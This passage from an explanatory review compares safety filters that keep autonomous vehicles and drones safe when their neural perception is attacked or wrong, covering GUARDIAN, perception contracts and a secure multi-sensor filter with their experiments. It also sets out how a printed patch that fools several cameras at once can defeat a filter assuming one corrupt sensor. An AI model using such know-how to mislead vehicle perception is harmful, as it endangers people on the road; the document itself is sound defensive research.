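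The filter then consults a reachability value function V, calculated in advance against the worst disturbances that the designers allow for, such as gusts or modelling errors. For a proposed action u, it computes

Φ(X, u) = min V( f(s, u, d) ) over all states s in X and disturbances d

Φ is the worst-case safety value of the next state. If Φ is at least zero, the filter leaves the action unchanged. Otherwise, it replaces the action with the one that has the highest Φ.

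Sometimes even the best action has a negative Φ. The other filters in this section would then permit no action, but GUARDIAN can still guarantee safety. In the braking example, suppose the car is 22 metres from the obstacle and the next image makes it look 17 metres away, with a possible error of 5 metres. The obstacle could be only 12 metres away, too close for the car to stop in time. But full braking is the best action at every possible distance, and since the car can still stop in time from 22 metres, full braking keeps it safe, although the estimate alone doesn't show this.

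Rober and colleagues prove this for any system in which the same direction of control helps every state that might be in danger. For example, an aircraft that might be near or beyond the left edge of a runway should turn right, whichever is true. If the set of possible positions reached both edges, no single direction would help in every position, and the proof would no longer apply.

#### The taxiing test

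The main simulation is the earlier runway example, with 8-by-16-pixel images from the flight simulator X-Plane. The runway extends 10 metres to either side of its centreline, and the steering rule can turn the rudder up to 12 degrees either way, ten times a second. The attacker uses projected gradient descent with ε = 0.021.

GUARDIAN keeps the aircraft on the runway from a starting position where the same attack drives the unfiltered aircraft off it. On the 3-metre stretch where the set of possible positions extends past the edge, the filter responds with a full right turn. Each step takes about 0.03 seconds, well within the 0.1 seconds available.

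To check the theorem, Rober and colleagues also sampled 100,000 trajectories, all of which stayed on the runway. Each started from a different position that the first image allowed, followed the same steering commands with random disturbances, and had to remain consistent with the later images. The samples therefore test whether the commands were safe wherever the aircraft might have been in this one run, rather than testing 100,000 separate attacks. Other runs could reach states where the possible positions are more widely spread.

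#### Does it brake or steer less than the alternatives?

A second simulation shows how GUARDIAN adapts to the strength of an attack. A vehicle estimates its position from its distances to four landmarks, and the attacker can change each measured distance slightly. The estimate is fairly hard to shift when the landmarks form a square, but the same attack moves it much further in certain places when they form a triangle, and GUARDIAN keeps the vehicle further from the boundary there. GUARDIAN kept the vehicle safe in all 20 runs with each layout, whereas a standard reachability filter did not.

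Rober and colleagues then compared GUARDIAN with the barrier-function filters on a vehicle that moves along a line. They chose a sensor that is much more sensitive at one end of the safe range. By the paper's formula, a measurement error of 0.1 shifts the estimate by about 0.4 near the lower limit but only about 0.02 near the upper one. Nanayakkara and colleagues' filter keeps the margin needed for the larger error at both ends. GUARDIAN lets the vehicle go close to the upper limit and stops it early at the lower one. The measurement-robust filter uses the same error bounds as GUARDIAN but is still more cautious. Daş and colleagues' filter is less cautious and lets the vehicle cross the lower limit.

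When the measurement error doubled to 0.2, the measurement-robust filter found no permitted action and the other two barrier filters no longer protected the original safe set, but GUARDIAN kept the vehicle inside it. The result is clear, but the problem was very simple, with one state, one action and no neural network. The test also used a sensor chosen by GUARDIAN's own designers, and its uneven sensitivity is exactly the property that GUARDIAN handles well.

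#### What GUARDIAN assumes

The bound ε must be at least as large as the perturbation, and a printed patch easily exceeds 0.021. The set X might then exclude the true state without looking unusual, and the filter would still rely on it. A bound large enough to cover the patch would probably make X so large that no single steering direction would suit every state in it. GUARDIAN is therefore a defence against small digital perturbations, and its experiments did not include a physical patch. The reachability filter only needs a set that contains the true state, so a certificate designed for patches could in principle supply one.

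The allowance for the network's ordinary errors has to be right as well, and tests on clean images can't prove that it always will be.

The proof also covers only systems with one control input, such as a rudder. Rober and colleagues handled the two inputs in the landmark test by splitting the problem into two independent parts. That split is harder for a car because braking affects how well it can steer. The condition that all endangered states share a safe direction must be checked at every step while the vehicle is moving, since it depends on how the network responds to the current image. The grid for the value function also soon becomes too large as variables are added. With 100 points for each variable, three variables need a million points and six need a trillion.

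### Acting on the riskiest state

Engineers can also describe a network's errors from data. A perception contract is a function M that maps each true state x to the set of outputs the network might produce. The network's real outputs must always fall within this set, and the vehicle must remain safe whichever output in the set the controller receives.

The vehicle can't look up M(x) while driving because it doesn't know x. Miao and colleagues therefore reverse the contract:

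M⁻¹(y) = { x : y is in M(x) }

The software takes the set of states that could have produced the output y, picks the riskiest one, and passes it to the ordinary controller. If an output of 27 metres could come from any actual distance between 22 and 30 metres, the controller acts as if the car ahead were 22 metres away.

This preserves safety if an action that is safe for a riskier state is also safe for every less risky one. Braking generally meets this condition, but steering may not, because a car near the left edge of its lane and one near the right edge are equally at risk but need opposite corrections. GUARDIAN's shared safe direction addresses the same problem.

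Miao and colleagues learned the reversed contract from three hours of simulated driving, using a network that outputs many plausible states instead of one. They tested it in 54 cruise-control scenarios, which combined three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With the original perception, the car broke the safety requirement in 45 scenarios. The correction prevented the violation in 33 of these (73%) and kept the other nine scenarios safe. The 33 corrected runs took on average 2.8% longer than with perfect perception, so the correction did not work simply by making the car drive very slowly. But completion time would not reveal brief, harsh interventions, and in one example the correction steered sharply where the road began to bend more.

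The correction's success varied widely with the controller. On the same roads and in the same weather, it recovered all 15 unsafe scenarios with one controller, 12 with another and 6 with the third. Miao and colleagues trace the 12 failures across the three controllers to moments when the true state was outside the predicted set. On separate test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

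Weather and road conditions caused all of these errors, not attackers, which affects how to interpret the 91.2%. In fog, the remaining 8.8% may be scattered moments from which the car can recover. An attacker would search for images that fall into that 8.8% and try to keep the car there.

The information available from one camera also limits what any correction can do. In *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception*, Sun, Musavi and colleagues (2022) train a controller together with a barrier function to be safe for a whole set of possible states. They note that the method can fail if perception gives the same output for very different states, because the output no longer contains enough information to choose an action. Their algorithm then lists the outputs that caused the failure so that engineers can improve the perception. An attacker with a successful patch creates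 this ambiguity deliberately, so the controller needs information from another source.

### Several sensors and one patch

*Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) combines sensors without trusting any of them in advance. It assumes an attacker controls up to s of the vehicle's p sensors and can make them report anything. For every group of p − s sensors, the filter checks whether a single recent path of the vehicle could explain all their readings, allowing for ordinary noise. Each group that passes contributes a plausible current state. The filter then permits only actions that are safe for all the plausible states, with a margin around each for the noise.

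To tolerate s corrupted sensors, this method needs the vehicle's state to remain calculable after the loss of any s of them, which depends on what the remaining sensors measure. Tan and colleagues' drone has eight sensor readings, two for each of its two horizontal position coordinates and two for each corresponding velocity, and it can lose any one of them. It can't tolerate the corruption of any two, because if an attacker corrupts both readings of one position coordinate, the velocity sensors still show how far the drone has moved but not where it started. The computation also grows with s, since eight sensors make 8 groups if one may be corrupt and 28 if two may be.

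In hardware tests, Tan and colleagues altered the sensor readings of a drone that had to stay within a virtual boundary. The drone behaved safely only with the filter. The guarantee assumes that there is always at least one action that is safe for every plausible state, which they describe as hard to verify in general. When no such action existed, the filter commanded the drone to stop in the air, an option that has no equivalent for a car on a motorway.

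The filter tolerates a fixed number of corrupted sensors, s, but a patch can corrupt several at once. Suppose a car has one camera and one radar, and the designer sets s = 1. A patch makes the camera place an obstacle 27 metres away, while the radar correctly measures 22. Either could be wrong, so the filter treats both distances as plausible and brakes for the shorter one.

Adding two more cameras makes the car less safe if the same patch causes the same error in all three. With s still at 1, the filter searches for groups of three sensors whose measurements agree. The three cameras pass this check, and every group that includes the radar fails it, so the filter discards the only correct measurement and brakes for 27 metres. The designer assumed one corrupt sensor, but a single printed pattern produced three. Cameras at different angles, or with different networks, might not all make the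 same error, but patches often transfer well enough that a designer should count cameras with a shared view as one sensor.

The original pair of sensors has a different weakness. If a patch makes the obstacle look 12 metres away, the filter has to allow for that distance too, and the car brakes as hard as it can when 5.5 m/s² would be enough. On an open road, a patch could stop the car in the same way for an obstacle that isn't there. Adding a LiDAR would largely solve both problems. The radar and the LiDAR would agree on the correct distance, and the filter could ignore the camera, unless the attacker used an object or false laser signals that can mislead a camera and a LiDAR together.
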